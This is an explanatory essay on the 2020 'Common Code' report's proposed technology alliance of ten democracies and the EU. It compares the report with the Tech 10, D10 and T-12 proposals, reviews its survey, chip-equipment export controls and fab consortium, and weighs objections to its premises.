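# The Technology Alliance of Democracies Proposed in "Common Code" (2020)

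## The 2020 report and the rival proposals of the time

In October 2020, *Common Code* (Rasser, Arcesati and colleagues, 2020), by five researchers working through think tanks in Washington, Berlin and Tokyo, proposed a technology alliance, a standing body through which ten democracies and the European Union (EU) would coordinate their technology policies. The founding countries would be Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, with the EU as a non-voting core member. No formal treaty would bind them. Members would cooperate on supply chains for computer chips, export controls (legal requirements to obtain a government licence before selling certain goods or know-how abroad), funding for digital networks, and standards and norms for the use of new technologies. Artificial intelligence (AI) was one of several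 fields covered, along with quantum computing, biotechnology and telecommunications.

"Common Code" appeared during a quarrel among allies over Huawei, the Chinese company that led the world market in 5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks. American officials believed that Huawei could spy on Western communications, or shut a network down, on orders from Beijing. The British government thought it could manage the risk, and in January 2020 it allowed Huawei to build up to 35 per cent of the country's 5G infrastructure, according to an agency report in the South China Morning Post, *Britain wants US to form a 10-nation 5G alliance to cut reliance*. President Donald Trump was furious. In May the United States announced sanctions that deprived Huawei of reliable chip manufacturing, which led Britain to decide in July to remove the company from its 5G networks by 2027. The two governments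 had never agreed on how dangerous the equipment was. The House of Commons Defence Committee observed in *The Security of 5G* (2020) that technical experts on the two sides of the Atlantic had reached contrasting conclusions.

The pandemic gave governments another reason to worry about dependence on China. By June 2020 the United States, the EU and Japan were considering how to rely less on Chinese medicines and medical equipment, according to Brattberg and Judah's *Forget the G-7, Build the D-10* (2020). Legislators in several countries wanted to bring manufacturing home. Rasser and colleagues feared that the democracies would do this separately and create barriers for each other. They also cited Beijing's 80.5 per cent tariff on Australian barley, imposed after Canberra called for an investigation into the outbreak, as a sign of how China could use trade against one country at a time. They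 described technology policy among the democracies as "largely ad hoc, stovepiped, and disjointed".

### Who wrote "Common Code", and how

The lead author, Martijn Rasser, was a former CIA officer and a senior fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the Washington think tank that started the project. Coauthors Ainikki Riikonen and Monika Bochert also worked on it at CNAS. Rebecca Arcesati was an analyst at the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS) in Berlin, where she studied how Chinese technology policy affected Europe. Shin Oya, of the Asia Pacific Initiative in Tokyo, had spent much of his career at the Japan Bank for International Cooperation, a state-owned lender. The money came from Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic venture of Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Wendy Schmidt. The authors took sole responsibility for the content.

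The work ran from March to June 2020. CNAS first wrote a discussion draft and put it online for comment. The project leaders then held three virtual workshops, scheduled to suit Washington, Tokyo and Berlin, and sent a 22-question survey to more than 600 people. They also reviewed existing international organisations and interviewed stakeholders individually. They had invited nearly 700 officials, executives and scholars from 16 countries, and nearly 200 took part. This was a lot of consultation for a think-tank report, but the draft that participants received already argued that a new international organisation was needed, so the exercise was better suited to improving the design than to testing that need.

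Versions of the report circulated before publication. The printed record of a Senate Banking subcommittee's July 22, 2020 hearing on economic competition with China, *U.S.–China* (2020), lists a document with the same title and subtitle among its additional material, though committees can add such material after the hearing. In September an Axios reporter saw a version with 14 recommendations, one more than in the published report, according to *How democracies can push back on China's growing tech dominance*. Rasser complained to Axios that the American response to China had so far been to "prop up an inefficient industry" with sanctions and tariffs. He wanted the democracies to focus on outcompeting China. CNAS launched the finished report at a virtual event on October 21, according to MERICS's *Addressing the China Challenge to Democratic Technology Policy*.

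### The Tech 10 and the D10

"Common Code" acknowledged two forerunners of its proposed alliance, a "Tech 10" that former American officials had advocated and a "Democracy 10" that it attributed to the United Kingdom. Both are minilateral groups, which are small, usually informal sets of states formed for a particular purpose, as opposed to large treaty bodies.

The notes on CNAS's page for *Common Code* (2020) cite work at Stanford University by Anja Manuel and Pavneet Singh for the Tech 10. Manuel had handled South Asia policy at the State Department from 2005 to 2007, and Singh had managed economic relations with China and India at the White House. Manuel presented the idea in a public talk in Palo Alto in May 2019. Her summary, the Freeman Spogli Institute's *How to Win the Technology Race with China*, describes the group mainly as a place to write norms on matters such as state surveillance,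 human gene editing and the use of robots in war. Manuel would not have excluded China if it accepted the group's standards.

Five months later, *Compete, Contest and Collaborate* (Manuel, Singh and Paine, 2019) proposed a more specific and more defensive plan. It named ten inaugural members: the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany, Israel, Japan, South Korea, India and Australia. Other countries could apply if they agreed to the same standards. The members would exchange intelligence and coordinate cybersecurity, restrictions on foreign investment and narrow export controls. They might also pool money and talent for basic research in AI, chips and quantum computing. Ministries of technology, defence and intelligence could jointly lead the meetings.

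Manuel and her coauthors were concerned that Chinese investment had moved to other countries after the United States made it harder for Chinese investors to buy into American technology companies. Chinese investment in Indian start-ups rose from $600 million in 2016 to $5.5 billion in 2018, and investment in Germany also rose until Germany tightened its own rules late in 2018. American restrictions may not have caused the whole rise, since Indian start-ups were attracting investors for other reasons too. Still, a restriction that one country adopts alone could plausibly just send buyers to another country, which may also explain why India was on the list.

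The Tech 10 takes up about a page of a paper that is otherwise about American policy, such as research budgets, science teaching and visas. That page includes nothing about voting or a secretariat, and little about how the ten would settle a disagreement. So Rasser and colleagues had some reason to write that the work needed to create such a body "has been elusive", and they offered their own report as the missing design. The labels have since become less distinct. In *How Should Democracies Confront China's Digital Rise?*, a November 2020 article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Steven Feldstein used "T-10" for the sort of alliance under discussion that autumn, although Manuel's ten countries differ from the ten in "Common Code".

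On May 29, 2020, The Times of London reported that Britain wanted to form a club, the D10, to develop alternatives to Chinese technology. It would comprise the G7 (the United States, Japan, Germany, France, the United Kingdom, Italy and Canada) and Australia, India and South Korea. One option was to channel investment into telecommunications companies in the ten countries. The name and membership rest on the newspaper's account, because the government confirmed much less. Bloomberg News, in *U.K., allies plan alternatives to Huawei as China tensions grow* (2020), reported that the prime minister's spokesman, James Slack, told reporters Britain was looking for new suppliers and had been "speaking with our allies about" it.

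In July a member of parliament asked whether the D10 existed yet. Oliver Dowden, the minister responsible for telecommunications, replied that the proposal had come "not by the UK Government but, I believe, by the Atlantic Forum", according to the transcript in Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Debates between Oliver Dowden and Gavin Robinson* (2020). He added that Britain was working with all the D10 countries. The Defence Committee supported the principle in October but wrote that "it is not yet clear what the purpose of this alliance is". The government replied in December that different groupings suit different issues, and did not commit to creating this one. "Common Code" cites a "recent call" from the United Kingdom, through a Reuters summary of the Times story, but that call fell short of a government proposal.

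Dowden probably meant the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank with a D-10 of its own. The name dates from a 2008 State Department initiative that brought together the heads of policy planning from allied foreign ministries. Since 2014 the council has run a regular forum for such officials from nine countries and the EU, according to its *About the Forum*. India has attended only as an occasional observer. The forum covers the defence of a "rules-based democratic order" in general, whereas the British proposal was about 5G and supply chains. Brattberg and Judah thought this narrow focus was a strength. They argued that the club could start quickly because every democratic power agreed that it had a problem in those two areas and could not solve it alone. They did not regard the club as an alliance against China.

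Boris Johnson, the British prime minister, invited the leaders of Australia, India, South Korea and South Africa to the G7 summit of June 2021. Jain, Kroenig and colleagues (2021), in *From the G7 to a D-10*, read the invitations as support for the idea of a D-10, but they still wanted a formal one. They would have admitted India only after doubts about its like-mindedness had eased.

### The T-12 and the choice of members

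Eight days before the launch of "Common Code", Jared Cohen and Richard Fontaine published a third proposal, *Uniting the Techno-Democracies* (2020), in Foreign Affairs. At the time, Cohen ran Jigsaw, a technology unit at Google, and Fontaine was chief executive of CNAS, the think tank that was about to publish Rasser's report. They used "techno-democracy" to mean a liberal democracy with an advanced economy and a leading technology sector, and listed twelve to start with: the United States, France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada, South Korea, Finland, Sweden, India and Israel.

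Cohen and Fontaine took the early G7 as their model. In 1973 the American treasury secretary, George Shultz, invited the finance ministers of France, the United Kingdom and West Germany to informal talks in the White House library. Japan soon joined them, then Italy and Canada, and the meetings became an institution. The T-12 would likewise begin as an informal group, without a large secretariat or a promise of mutual defence. Its first tasks would include sharing information on supply chains and the risks of Chinese 5G equipment, and agreeing on rules for facial recognition. They wanted it to reach about 20 members within five years. Italy, the Netherlands and countries such as Brazil, Chile, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa could join by then. They left out the EU because including it would add too much complexity.

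Fontaine's aims were close to those of "Common Code". He told a journalist that a club could "regain the initiative in global technology competition", promote its members' norms and coordinate their response (Heath 2020, *Russia is winning the Arctic long game*). "Common Code" describes the purpose of its alliance in nearly the same words. Manuel served on an advisory board of CNAS. These overlaps make the agreement among the Tech 10, the T-12 and "Common Code" that such a body was necessary weaker evidence than three separate endorsements would be. Their disagreement over members is more informative, since people who wanted much the same thing still drew up different lists.

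| | Tech 10 (October 2019) | D10, as reported (May 2020) | T-12 (October 2020) | Technology alliance (October 2020) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, UK, US | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| India | Yes | Yes | Yes | Possible later member |
| Italy | No | Yes | Possible later member | Yes |
| Netherlands | No | No | Possible later member | Yes |
| Israel | Yes | No | Yes | No |
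| Finland, Sweden | No | No | Yes | No |
| European Union | No | No | No | Core member without a vote |

Eight countries are on every list. "Common Code" proposes the D10's countries, with the Netherlands in place of India, plus the EU. This is the membership of the Atlantic Council's older forum with the Netherlands added.

Chip-making equipment, the machines used to manufacture semiconductors, best explains the addition of the Netherlands. American, Japanese and Dutch companies dominate the business, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. Rasser and colleagues wanted the alliance to align its export controls on such equipment from the beginning. Without the Dutch government, which licenses ASML's exports, an agreement would not have covered the company's machines. Cohen and Fontaine also favoured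 such controls, but they proposed that the group take them up later and that the Netherlands join later.

The South China Morning Post noted that Finland's Nokia and Sweden's Ericsson were Europe's only existing alternatives to Huawei for 5G antennas and relay masts. Yet the D10, whose reported purpose was to replace Huawei, included neither country. One explanation is that the British government wanted new suppliers, and by the end of 2020 it was talking to companies including South Korea's Samsung and Japan's NEC. Another is that whoever drew up the list started with the G7 and added to it. Italy fits the second explanation because it is on the D10 list, which starts from the G7, but not on the Tech 10 or T-12 lists, which start from technology sectors.

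"Common Code" falls between these methods. Its criteria for members were a large economy, broad technological capability, a commitment to liberal democracy and human rights, and existing defence and intelligence ties. The first criterion probably counted against Israel, Finland and Sweden, whose economies are all smaller than that of the Netherlands. Cohen and Fontaine wanted Israel for its start-ups, but expected Europeans to object to the Israeli firm NSO Group selling spyware to autocracies. They thought the T-12 would be a good place to debate the issue.

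India shows the difference in purpose most clearly. A group that wants to close off routes for Chinese investment, or to gather as much market power as possible, has good reason to include it. But a large member with a tradition of nonalignment is a risk to a group that must act by consensus on export controls. Rasser and his coauthors, who had also gathered from Indian officials that they were not interested, left India for later. The EU has a seat for a practical reason, because it holds powers over research funding, competition and the internal market that its member states cannot exercise for it.

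None of the four lists includes Taiwan, although it is home to TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, and chips were a critical technology in every proposal except the British government's. Cohen and Fontaine did suggest that Taiwan could join later, and said its lack of recognised statehood might call for "creative diplomacy".

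## How the alliance would be organised and what it would do first

Seven of the thirteen recommendations by Rasser and colleagues deal with setting up the alliance, five with its first tasks and one with a longer-term agenda.

### Members and outside partners

"Common Code" recommends a small core group on the grounds that a larger one would make decisions slowly. At the launch event, Rasser put the ideal size at about 10 to 12 countries (transcript in CNAS, 2020). Governments outside the core could join individual projects and contribute expertise that the core lacked, but they would have no vote. The paper suggests working with Estonia and New Zealand on cybersecurity, Finland and Sweden on telecommunications, Austria and Switzerland on quantum computing, and Israel on robotics.

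Full membership would be harder to obtain. The founders would consider new members only after the alliance had proved that it worked, and would have to agree unanimously on each one. "Common Code" named one candidate, India. Conversations with Indian officials in March 2020 had counted against inviting it at the start, but by October they were already becoming out of date. Shin Oya told the launch audience that India might reconsider, since it hoped that Japanese companies would move there from China. Rasser pointed to India's closer ties with the Quad, its security grouping with Australia, Japan and the United States. He said India might even want a seat from the first day, and that he would welcome this.

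The EU was given a seat because European participants in the consultation, from countries outside the proposed group, argued strongly for it. It would take part in actions within its legal powers but would only observe when a decision required consensus among its member states. Rasser said at the launch that the EU was denied a vote to keep decisions quick. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament who gave the keynote speech, objected that dealing with individual member states could undermine a stronger European position. She preferred the largest possible bloc of democracies, which would have more leverage over technology companies.

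Her objection has some force in areas such as data protection and market rules, where France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands would each have a vote even though all 27 EU countries share the same rules. Separate votes make more sense for national security, which each EU government still handles itself.

### An informal body that decides by consensus

Despite its name, the alliance would involve no promise of mutual defence. Oya said at the launch that even calling it a starting point for one would be an overstatement. It would also have no treaty or physical headquarters because, Rasser said, most of the people consulted had advised against them. He wanted to start informally and build on that as the group became more effective.

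A small permanent secretariat would organise meetings and manage the actions members agreed on. Temporary working groups and task forces from government, industry and civil society would provide the expertise. "Common Code" cites the Internet Engineering Task Force, an open community that develops technical standards for the internet, as a body that already works this way.

Heads of state and ministers would meet once a year to set the overall direction. Senior officials would meet quarterly to set goals, and mid-level officials would meet as needed to guide the work. The working groups would meet often. Ministries of foreign affairs, science, trade, economics and defence could all send representatives, with advice from intelligence agencies.

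Each country would have one vote, and any course of action would need consensus. Decisions that required members to align their regulations would most likely need unanimity. Once the alliance had matured, some members could go ahead with a project before the others were ready. "Common Code" models this on a procedure at Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of Pacific Rim economies, that lets a few members start work on an issue and seek wider agreement later. For example, two or more alliance members might draft rules for gene editing that the rest could adopt.

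Rasser estimated at the launch that all this could be set up in about a year, counting from the American president's first calls to other leaders to a first meeting of heads of state, who would announce the alliance. The estimate therefore assumes that Washington takes the initiative, and it excludes the time needed to negotiate an export control or build a chip plant. The authors left the cost of the alliance and the barriers to carrying out their recommendations for follow-up work.

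### The survey behind the design

The survey that informed these choices was open from April 14 to May 11, 2020. Rasser and colleagues sent it to 643 people, 407 of them in North America, and received 66 replies. Forty came from the United States, ten from Germany and only two from Japan. None came from Canada, France or South Korea, three of the ten proposed members. Government was the most common affiliation, with 22 replies, followed by think tanks with 18 and industry with 11.

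Fifty-two people answered whether democracies needed a new group to coordinate technology policy. Thirty-seven said they needed one urgently, and 13 said it would be useful but was not a priority. The only "no" on offer was that effective channels already existed. Nobody chose it, but anyone who opposed the idea for another reason had to write in an answer. One respondent did, agreeing that like-minded countries should coordinate but objecting that the project was an attempt at technological decoupling from China, which would be against European interests.

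Some of the design follows the answers closely, and some of it does not:

| Choice by Rasser and colleagues | Answers in the survey |
|---|---|
| Small core group working with outside partners | 29 of 48 chose this; 7 preferred a large group |
| Large economy as a criterion for founding members | 7 of 48 would use economic indicators to pick additional partners; 32 would use technological capabilities |
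| EU as a core member without a vote | 12 of 48 wanted the EU in the core; 24 wanted its two or three most innovative economies |
| No treaty, small secretariat | 16 of 48 chose an umbrella organisation with a small secretariat, 11 an informal mechanism, and 15 a full international organisation or regime |
| One member, one vote | 29 of 48 chose this |
| Decisions by consensus | 15 of 48 chose consensus with the option to abstain; 20 chose some form of majority vote |
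| Aligned export controls | 17 of 52 rated export controls "very high" in importance; 29 gave that rating to information sharing |

The survey responses match the recommendations in "Common Code" least closely on how the alliance would make decisions. Consensus was the most popular single answer, but more respondents in total chose a simple or qualified majority. The survey's version of consensus also let members abstain, an option that "Common Code" does not include in its recommendation. One respondent warned that anything binding "is probably never going to be agreed by consensus".

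The gap between export controls and information sharing narrows when "high" ratings are also counted. By that measure, 38 of 52 respondents considered export controls important, compared with 46 for information sharing. The answers still fit Rebecca Arcesati's remark at the launch that better information sharing would be a relatively easy place to start.

A survey like this can collect objections and ideas and show which parts of a draft its readers dislike. It cannot show how common an opinion is among officials in ten countries, let alone whether their governments would join. The people who replied were probably keener on a technology alliance than the nine in ten who did not. The published totals also do not separate Americans from everyone else. Fifteen respondents did not call a new group urgent, and they could all have been among the 26 based outside the United States, which would make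 them a majority of that group.

### The four priorities

"Common Code" proposed that members make supply chains more resilient by coordinating to spread production across several countries, stockpile essential goods and keep the ability to increase output in a crisis. It did not call for cutting economic ties with China completely or for bringing all production home, since concentrating production anywhere creates a weak point. Rasser argued at the launch that building this resilience makes economic sense only if countries share the burden. Of 52 respondents, 49 rated supply chains a "high" or "very high" priority.

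Members would also protect technology from theft and unwanted transfer. Besides export controls, "Common Code" proposed a joint database of Chinese efforts to acquire foreign technology, listing companies, research institutes and individuals connected with China's military and security services. Members would also agree on which technologies count as critical, help small companies guard against espionage, and write common guidelines for research with partners in nondemocratic countries. The paper cited an independent commission's estimate that economic espionage cost the United States more than $300 billion a year, and that China was responsible for 50 to 80 per cent of it. It also criticised Washington's efforts to bring allies into line, including its lobbying against Huawei, for often offering those allies little in return.

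The alliance would fund digital infrastructure in poorer countries and middle powers that might otherwise depend on opaque loans and insecure equipment. "Common Code" recommends a multinational investment mechanism, but its explanation favours coordinating existing national agencies, which would meet less political resistance than creating a joint one. This effort would build on the Blue Dot Network, through which the United States, Japan and Australia certify infrastructure projects as transparent and financially sustainable. The alliance would also promote open radio access networks, which use public technical standards so that a mobile operator can combine equipment from different companies without having to buy everything from one supplier.

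Huawei was also the main example in the paper's discussion of standards bodies, the international organisations that agree on technical specifications. According to "Common Code", Chinese government subsidies for taking part encouraged companies to submit as many proposals as possible, and the government often required Chinese representatives to back a preselected contender. Huawei's share of the essential patents grew greatly between 4G and 5G. The alliance would help companies from democracies send full delegations, and would push for reforms to prevent bloc voting. "Common Code" did not address the difficulty that ten governments coordinating their approach could look like a bloc themselves. Under the same priority, members would agree on norms for how governments and companies use technology.

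The longer-term agenda consisted of joint research, technology forecasting, data flows, interoperability, countering disinformation, and easier movement for scientists and engineers. Joint research was left for later although respondents rated it about as highly as the plan for shared chip plants, which was on the first list. One reason was that members would first have to settle who owned the resulting patents. The agenda was long even without these items. Feldstein doubted the value of such a group unless policymakers confined it to a core set of issues.

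### Chip-making equipment and the fab consortium

Export controls on chip-making equipment are the clearest example of something the members could do together but not alone. According to Khan and Flynn's *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (2020), this equipment can account for as much as 80 per cent of the cost of building a chip plant. Rasser and colleagues wrote that Japan, the United States and the Netherlands, all proposed members, produced 90 per cent of the world's supply of it. They gave no source, but six months earlier Khan and Flynn had put the three countries' share at over 90 per cent and China's at about 2 per cent.

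If only the United States stopped selling chipmaking machines to China, Chinese fabs could still buy lithography machines, because the only companies selling the models essential for chips with transistors of 90 nanometres or smaller were the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Nikon. For other steps, such as etching, Japanese companies could take over some of the American companies' customers. American firms would lose sales, and China might lose little. If the United States, Japan and the Netherlands all refused to sell, no other country could supply the full set of machines, and China would have to develop its own. Khan and Flynn expected this to be very difficult, because Chinese companies made only a small subset of the dozens of types of machine that a fab needs and lacked experienced engineers.

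Khan and Flynn estimated that joint controls could reduce Chinese companies' share of the world's chipmaking capacity from 15.2 to 10.6 per cent, or from 3 to 0.2 per cent when adjusted for the quality of the chips. Under the policy they had in mind, the three governments would stop licensing lithography machines that can make chips with transistors of 45 nanometres or smaller, and would normally refuse licences for other machines that only they and their allies could supply. Democracies would still sell finished chips to China for peaceful commercial purposes, so that Chinese fabs would not gain those customers. Rasser and colleagues recommended aligned controls without specifying the machines or the treatment of finished chips, so the estimates do not apply directly to their proposal.

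Only three of the ten members would have to agree for such controls to work. Even without an alliance, Washington persuaded the Dutch government in 2019 to cancel a licence to export the most advanced lithography machines to SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, according to *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* by CSIS, another Washington think tank. *Common Code* proposed that the other seven members help offset the costs, for instance by funding new fabs and joint research on the next generation of chips. This is a reasonable role for them if they pay, but if they do not, the consensus rule gives seven more governments a chance to block the controls.

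The 90 per cent premise now holds better for some machines than for others. By CSIS's count, Chinese companies supplied 3.2 per cent of the world's equipment in 2023, and 9.6 per cent of the equipment bought in China. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that China's market share rose between 2019 and 2024 from under 3 to almost 9 per cent in etching and cleaning tools, and from 2 to 7 per cent in deposition tools, which coat silicon with thin layers of material. Its share in lithography hardly changed, and in 2024 the Netherlands had 79 per cent of that market and Japan 17 per cent. So a joint refusal would still be very hard to get around in lithography, but less so in several other steps. CSET thinks recent export controls have pushed Chinese fabs towards domestic suppliers, but the controls cannot be the whole explanation, since Beijing had set targets for replacing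 foreign equipment as early as 2015.

The "fab consortium" would pool members' money to build chip production lines in various countries. Rasser and colleagues put the cost of a single plant at $10 billion to $20 billion. They worried about the world's reliance on Taiwan, which was vulnerable to Chinese espionage, sabotage or a blockade, and wanted more of the most advanced chips to be made elsewhere, citing TSMC's agreement with the United States as an example. The alliance would also help Taiwan screen investments and stop China from luring away its engineers.

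This proposal was much less developed than the one on equipment. "Common Code" did not say what each member would pay, where the plants would go or who would run them. At the price it gave, ten plants would cost between $100 billion and $200 billion. Khan and Flynn reported that China planned to spend $150 billion on its chip industry over ten years. They also found that only three companies had built or planned capacity for the most advanced chips, because rising costs had driven the others out. There may therefore be room for only a few such plants, and members would have to compete for them. At the launch, the moderator asked Rasser how the alliance would deal with governments that each wanted research and production at home. He conceded that the work would be difficult and expensive and that companies would have to make some sacrifices in the near term, but he argued that no country could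 manage it alone.

### What the authors ask for on AI

The most specific request on AI concerns surveillance, particularly facial recognition. "Common Code" calls on members to agree on how these tools should fit into existing law, what due process people should have, and which uses are acceptable or intolerable. Members would then promote the rules internationally and take measures against violations. Rasser and colleagues were thinking mostly of China, but they added that companies from democratic countries too often contribute to digital authoritarianism as well.

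The other requests in "Common Code" are more general. Members should set guidelines on "the proper use of AI", privacy, rights and ethics. They should also counter Chinese influence over technical standards, which the authors feared could make illiberal uses of AI easier. On norms, the alliance could work with the Global Partnership on AI, which the G7's technology ministers had agreed in May 2020 to form to promote AI based on shared values. The guidelines for research with nondemocratic countries should cover ethical and human rights risks, especially in frontier applications of AI and biotechnology. The equipment controls might well have affected AI more than any of these measures, since advanced AI depends on advanced chips, but "Common Code" justified them by the members' lead in chipmaking, without mentioning AI.

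"Common Code" also does not mention AI accidents or the possibility of people losing control of an AI system. Some survey respondents came closer to these subjects. One wanted members to exchange methods for testing military AI and reviewing its legality, and another listed lethal autonomous weapons among the threats that called for cooperation. Forty of 52 rated technology assessment "high" or "very high", and the survey gave the use of AI in warfare as an example of what would be assessed. The closest item in the final agenda is technology forecasting, where the paper's concerns are surveillance in smart cities and the division of the internet into separately controlled networks.

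## The argument for the alliance and the objections to each premise

Rasser and colleagues did not set out their case in numbered steps, but it comes down to five premises:

1. Countries that lead in emerging technologies gain economic, military and political strength for decades.
2. No democracy can keep such a lead alone.
3. No existing international body can coordinate the democracies' technology policies.
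4. The leading democracies agree enough on values and interests to act together.
5. A small group of them would do more good than harm.

### Technological leadership and lasting power

CNAS started the project "with the understanding that whoever leads" in AI, quantum computing, biotechnology and telecommunications will be stronger for decades. The workshops and the survey assumed this and did not test it. Others put it more strongly. An essay in the Taipei Times (2021), which called for an alliance of democracies to win the "digital race", endorsed Vladimir Putin's remark that the leader in AI will rule the world.

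Historians of technology have reason to doubt this. Lynn and Salzman (2022), in *Technology Globalization and Techno-nationalism*, wrote that technology has advanced through exchanges between countries, with different nations ahead at different times. In their view, policies that treated leadership as a zero-sum contest have proved futile and may even hasten a leader's decline. New America, a Washington think tank, likewise objected in a report that "techno-nationalists" assume that the United States and China are competing for one dominant position and that technology will decide who gets it.

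Huawei's history only partly supports either side. Its lead in 5G did little to protect it in 2020 from the US government, which could cut off its chip supply. This suggests that lasting power comes less from a general technological lead than from supplying things that others cannot replace. The case for the proposed controls on chip-making equipment depends only on this narrower claim.

Supporters of the alliance can also point to technical standards, which may outlast the lead that produced them because later equipment has to work with what people have already installed. Akira Amari, a senior legislator in Japan's governing party, argued in a video for CNAS's launch event that authoritarian governments make decisions much faster, so democracies must develop key technologies earlier if they want their values to shape the standards. The durability of standards is a good reason to care who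 is first in telecommunications, but this argument is harder to extend to fields where buyers can easily switch suppliers.

### Whether any democracy can lead alone

Rasser and colleagues argued that no country could by itself master every important technology, train all the talent and control all the supply chains. AI in 2026 is a hard case for this premise because one democracy leads alone in AI models. The strongest publicly available models come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and none of the other nine proposed members has a company at this level. A lead in this field might also help a company to extend it. In January, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that AI was already doing 90 per cent of the programming for Anthropic's products, including its AI models.

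The United States depends on Taiwanese manufacturing and Dutch lithography machines for its AI chips. But these are only a few suppliers, and Washington can negotiate with each separately, as it did with the Dutch government in 2019. Taiwan would not be a member of the alliance. The AI supply chain is therefore stronger evidence for cooperation among chipmaking countries than for a ten-member alliance.

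The premise is much more convincing for the other nine governments, which rely on foreign companies for the best models. Chinese developers have offered an alternative in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but they may not keep doing so. Vivek Chilukuri wrote for CNAS in 2026 that Beijing had announced draft export controls, a sign that it might be moving away from its long support for such models. The nine therefore have good reason to want an equal vote on technology policy, though the United States has less reason to give them one.

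Rasser expected the objection that Washington would dominate the alliance. He replied in October 2021, in the Observer Research Foundation's *The Case for an Alliance of Techno-Democracies*, that American industry itself depended on others for semiconductors and telecommunications equipment, which would give every member some influence. He wanted Europeans to think of dependence on allies as "shared techno-democratic sovereignty". Such influence is plausible for the Netherlands and Japan, whose machines American chip plants cannot easily replace, but less so for Italy or Australia.

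A questioner at the CNAS launch asked whether Europe's lag in AI would limit its role. Rasser called the lag "a bit of an obstacle" that Europe could overcome, and Arcesati was optimistic because of Europe's research institutions and the EU's new investment plans. Europe has not closed the gap in the most capable models since then. Ainikki Riikonen gave an answer that has held up better, saying that leadership in AI has many parts, including rules for managing data, and that Europe was ahead of the United States on those rules.

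### Why not use an existing body?

Rasser and colleagues reviewed more than a dozen organisations and initiatives. These four matter most to their argument:

| Body | What they valued | Why they thought it was not enough |
|---|---|---|
| G7 | Closest to the right size | Lacks key members; a focus on technology would take it far from its original purpose |
| Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), 37 countries | Data analysis, work with industry and civil society, norms for AI | Too big and diffuse |
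| NATO | Possible partner on cybersecurity | Too large; deals with only part of technology policy |
| Wassenaar Arrangement, 42 countries that coordinate export controls on arms and on goods with both civilian and military uses | Transparency about sensitive exports | Members have little incentive to share information, and the controls are hard to enforce |

"Common Code" makes a strong case for a new alliance where national security is involved. One survey respondent considered the OECD effective on many technology issues but unsuitable for those involving security. Russia belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement and can block its decisions, which require consensus. Cohen and Fontaine rejected NATO as the forum for their proposed T-12 because it concentrates on European security.

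The case against using the G7 is weaker. The G7 lacks only three of the ten proposed members (Australia, South Korea and the Netherlands), and a host can invite guests, as Britain did in 2021. The worry about the group's purpose is also odd, because Rasser and colleagues themselves noted that the G7 had already expanded from economic policy to Syria, North Korea's nuclear weapons and climate change, and adding technology would hardly be a bigger step.

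When asked about this at the CNAS launch, Arcesati said that the G7 had not been very active on technology, that individual members such as Canada and France had taken the initiative within it, and that it would need fundamental reform. That may be so, but a new organisation would start with no record of activity and would need the same leaders to give it their time.

Feldstein suggested that governments first repair their existing relationships, for example through the EU's reported plan to revive transatlantic cooperation on digital regulation. Rasser could answer this better a year later, when the G7, the Quad and a new US–EU Trade and Technology Council were all working on technology. He welcomed these efforts in his Observer Research Foundation article but warned that many uncoordinated coalitions could produce conflicting standards and rules. The danger is real, but a new alliance would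 be one more coalition adding to it unless governments let the alliance settle questions they were already discussing elsewhere.

### How far the democracies agree

Rasser and colleagues chose members partly for their shared liberal values, yet they also wrote that democracies "have not agreed among themselves on a positive agenda" for technology. These statements are compatible, since governments can share principles and still need a forum to turn them into policy. The argument for the alliance depends on whether more meetings could settle their disagreements.

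Huawei divided the countries that Britain reportedly wanted in its D10. Australia excluded the company early, and the United States followed and threatened to withhold intelligence from allies that bought its equipment. According to Cohen and Fontaine's article in Foreign Affairs, Canada and South Korea were still considering Huawei in October 2020. Germany had to consider a Chinese threat against its car industry. These governments disagreed about how risky Huawei was, but they also had different amounts to lose. An alliance could help with the disagreement about risk by pooling technical assessments. It could do much less about German carmakers' potential losses in China unless other members were willing to compensate them.

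Feldstein saw fundamental gaps between Europe and the United States on privacy, regulation and the use of data, and expected the EU's coming laws to cost American technology companies a lot of money. Rasser and colleagues acknowledged the division and put data flows on their longer-term agenda. They hoped that a small group could at least hold the "difficult but much-needed conversations". Postponing the subject was sensible, but it meant that the alliance would start without agreement on one of the main questions in technology policy.

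One survey respondent called decoupling from China contrary to European interests and wanted agreement on standards "with China, not against China". "Common Code" does not propose complete decoupling either, and Oya warned at the CNAS launch that it would weaken the economies on which national security depends. But the report does propose moving some supply chains, and acknowledges that even this would bring major costs and political risk. The respondent therefore overstated how much decoupling the plan involved, but identified a real conflict over who would pay for it. Riikonen had noticed at the workshops that Washington spoke of great-power competition while its partners asked more about shared prosperity.

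Cohen and Fontaine conceded that nobody should overstate how like-minded any group of states is. They took this as a reason to experiment with new structures, and thought members could use the T-12 to air their differences. Their argument answers the claim that disagreement makes such a group pointless, but it is less reassuring if the group needs consensus to act.

A different objection concerns the values themselves. In *Where Are the Techno-Democracies?*, an article for the journal Democracy, Wang, Kaltheuner and Brown (2022) criticised the United States for habitually presenting its own and its allies' technology as the democratic alternative to China's. The three worked at Human Rights Watch (2022), which has documented Chinese surveillance in detail. They did not treat the two systems as equivalent, and wrote that China's surveillance of its own citizens may have no precedent in modern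 history.

The critics first objected that talk of values can conceal protectionism. They argued that if the Trump administration had cared about privacy when it acted against the Chinese-owned app TikTok, it would have put a federal privacy law first, since American data brokers were selling sensitive information about almost everyone in the country. They also denied that technology from democracies automatically respects rights. North American companies had reportedly helped build China's internet censorship system, and American companies continued to supply parts, money and know-how for its surveillance. Some of these companies counted as "clean" under the Clean Network, the Trump administration's campaign against Chinese telecommunications suppliers. Finally, the critics thought it naive to expect designers to replace laws and oversight by building democratic values into a product.

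The American government's own surveillance was part of the problem. Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency, exposed it in 2013, but the core powers to collect data in bulk did not expire until seven years later, according to Human Rights Watch (2023).

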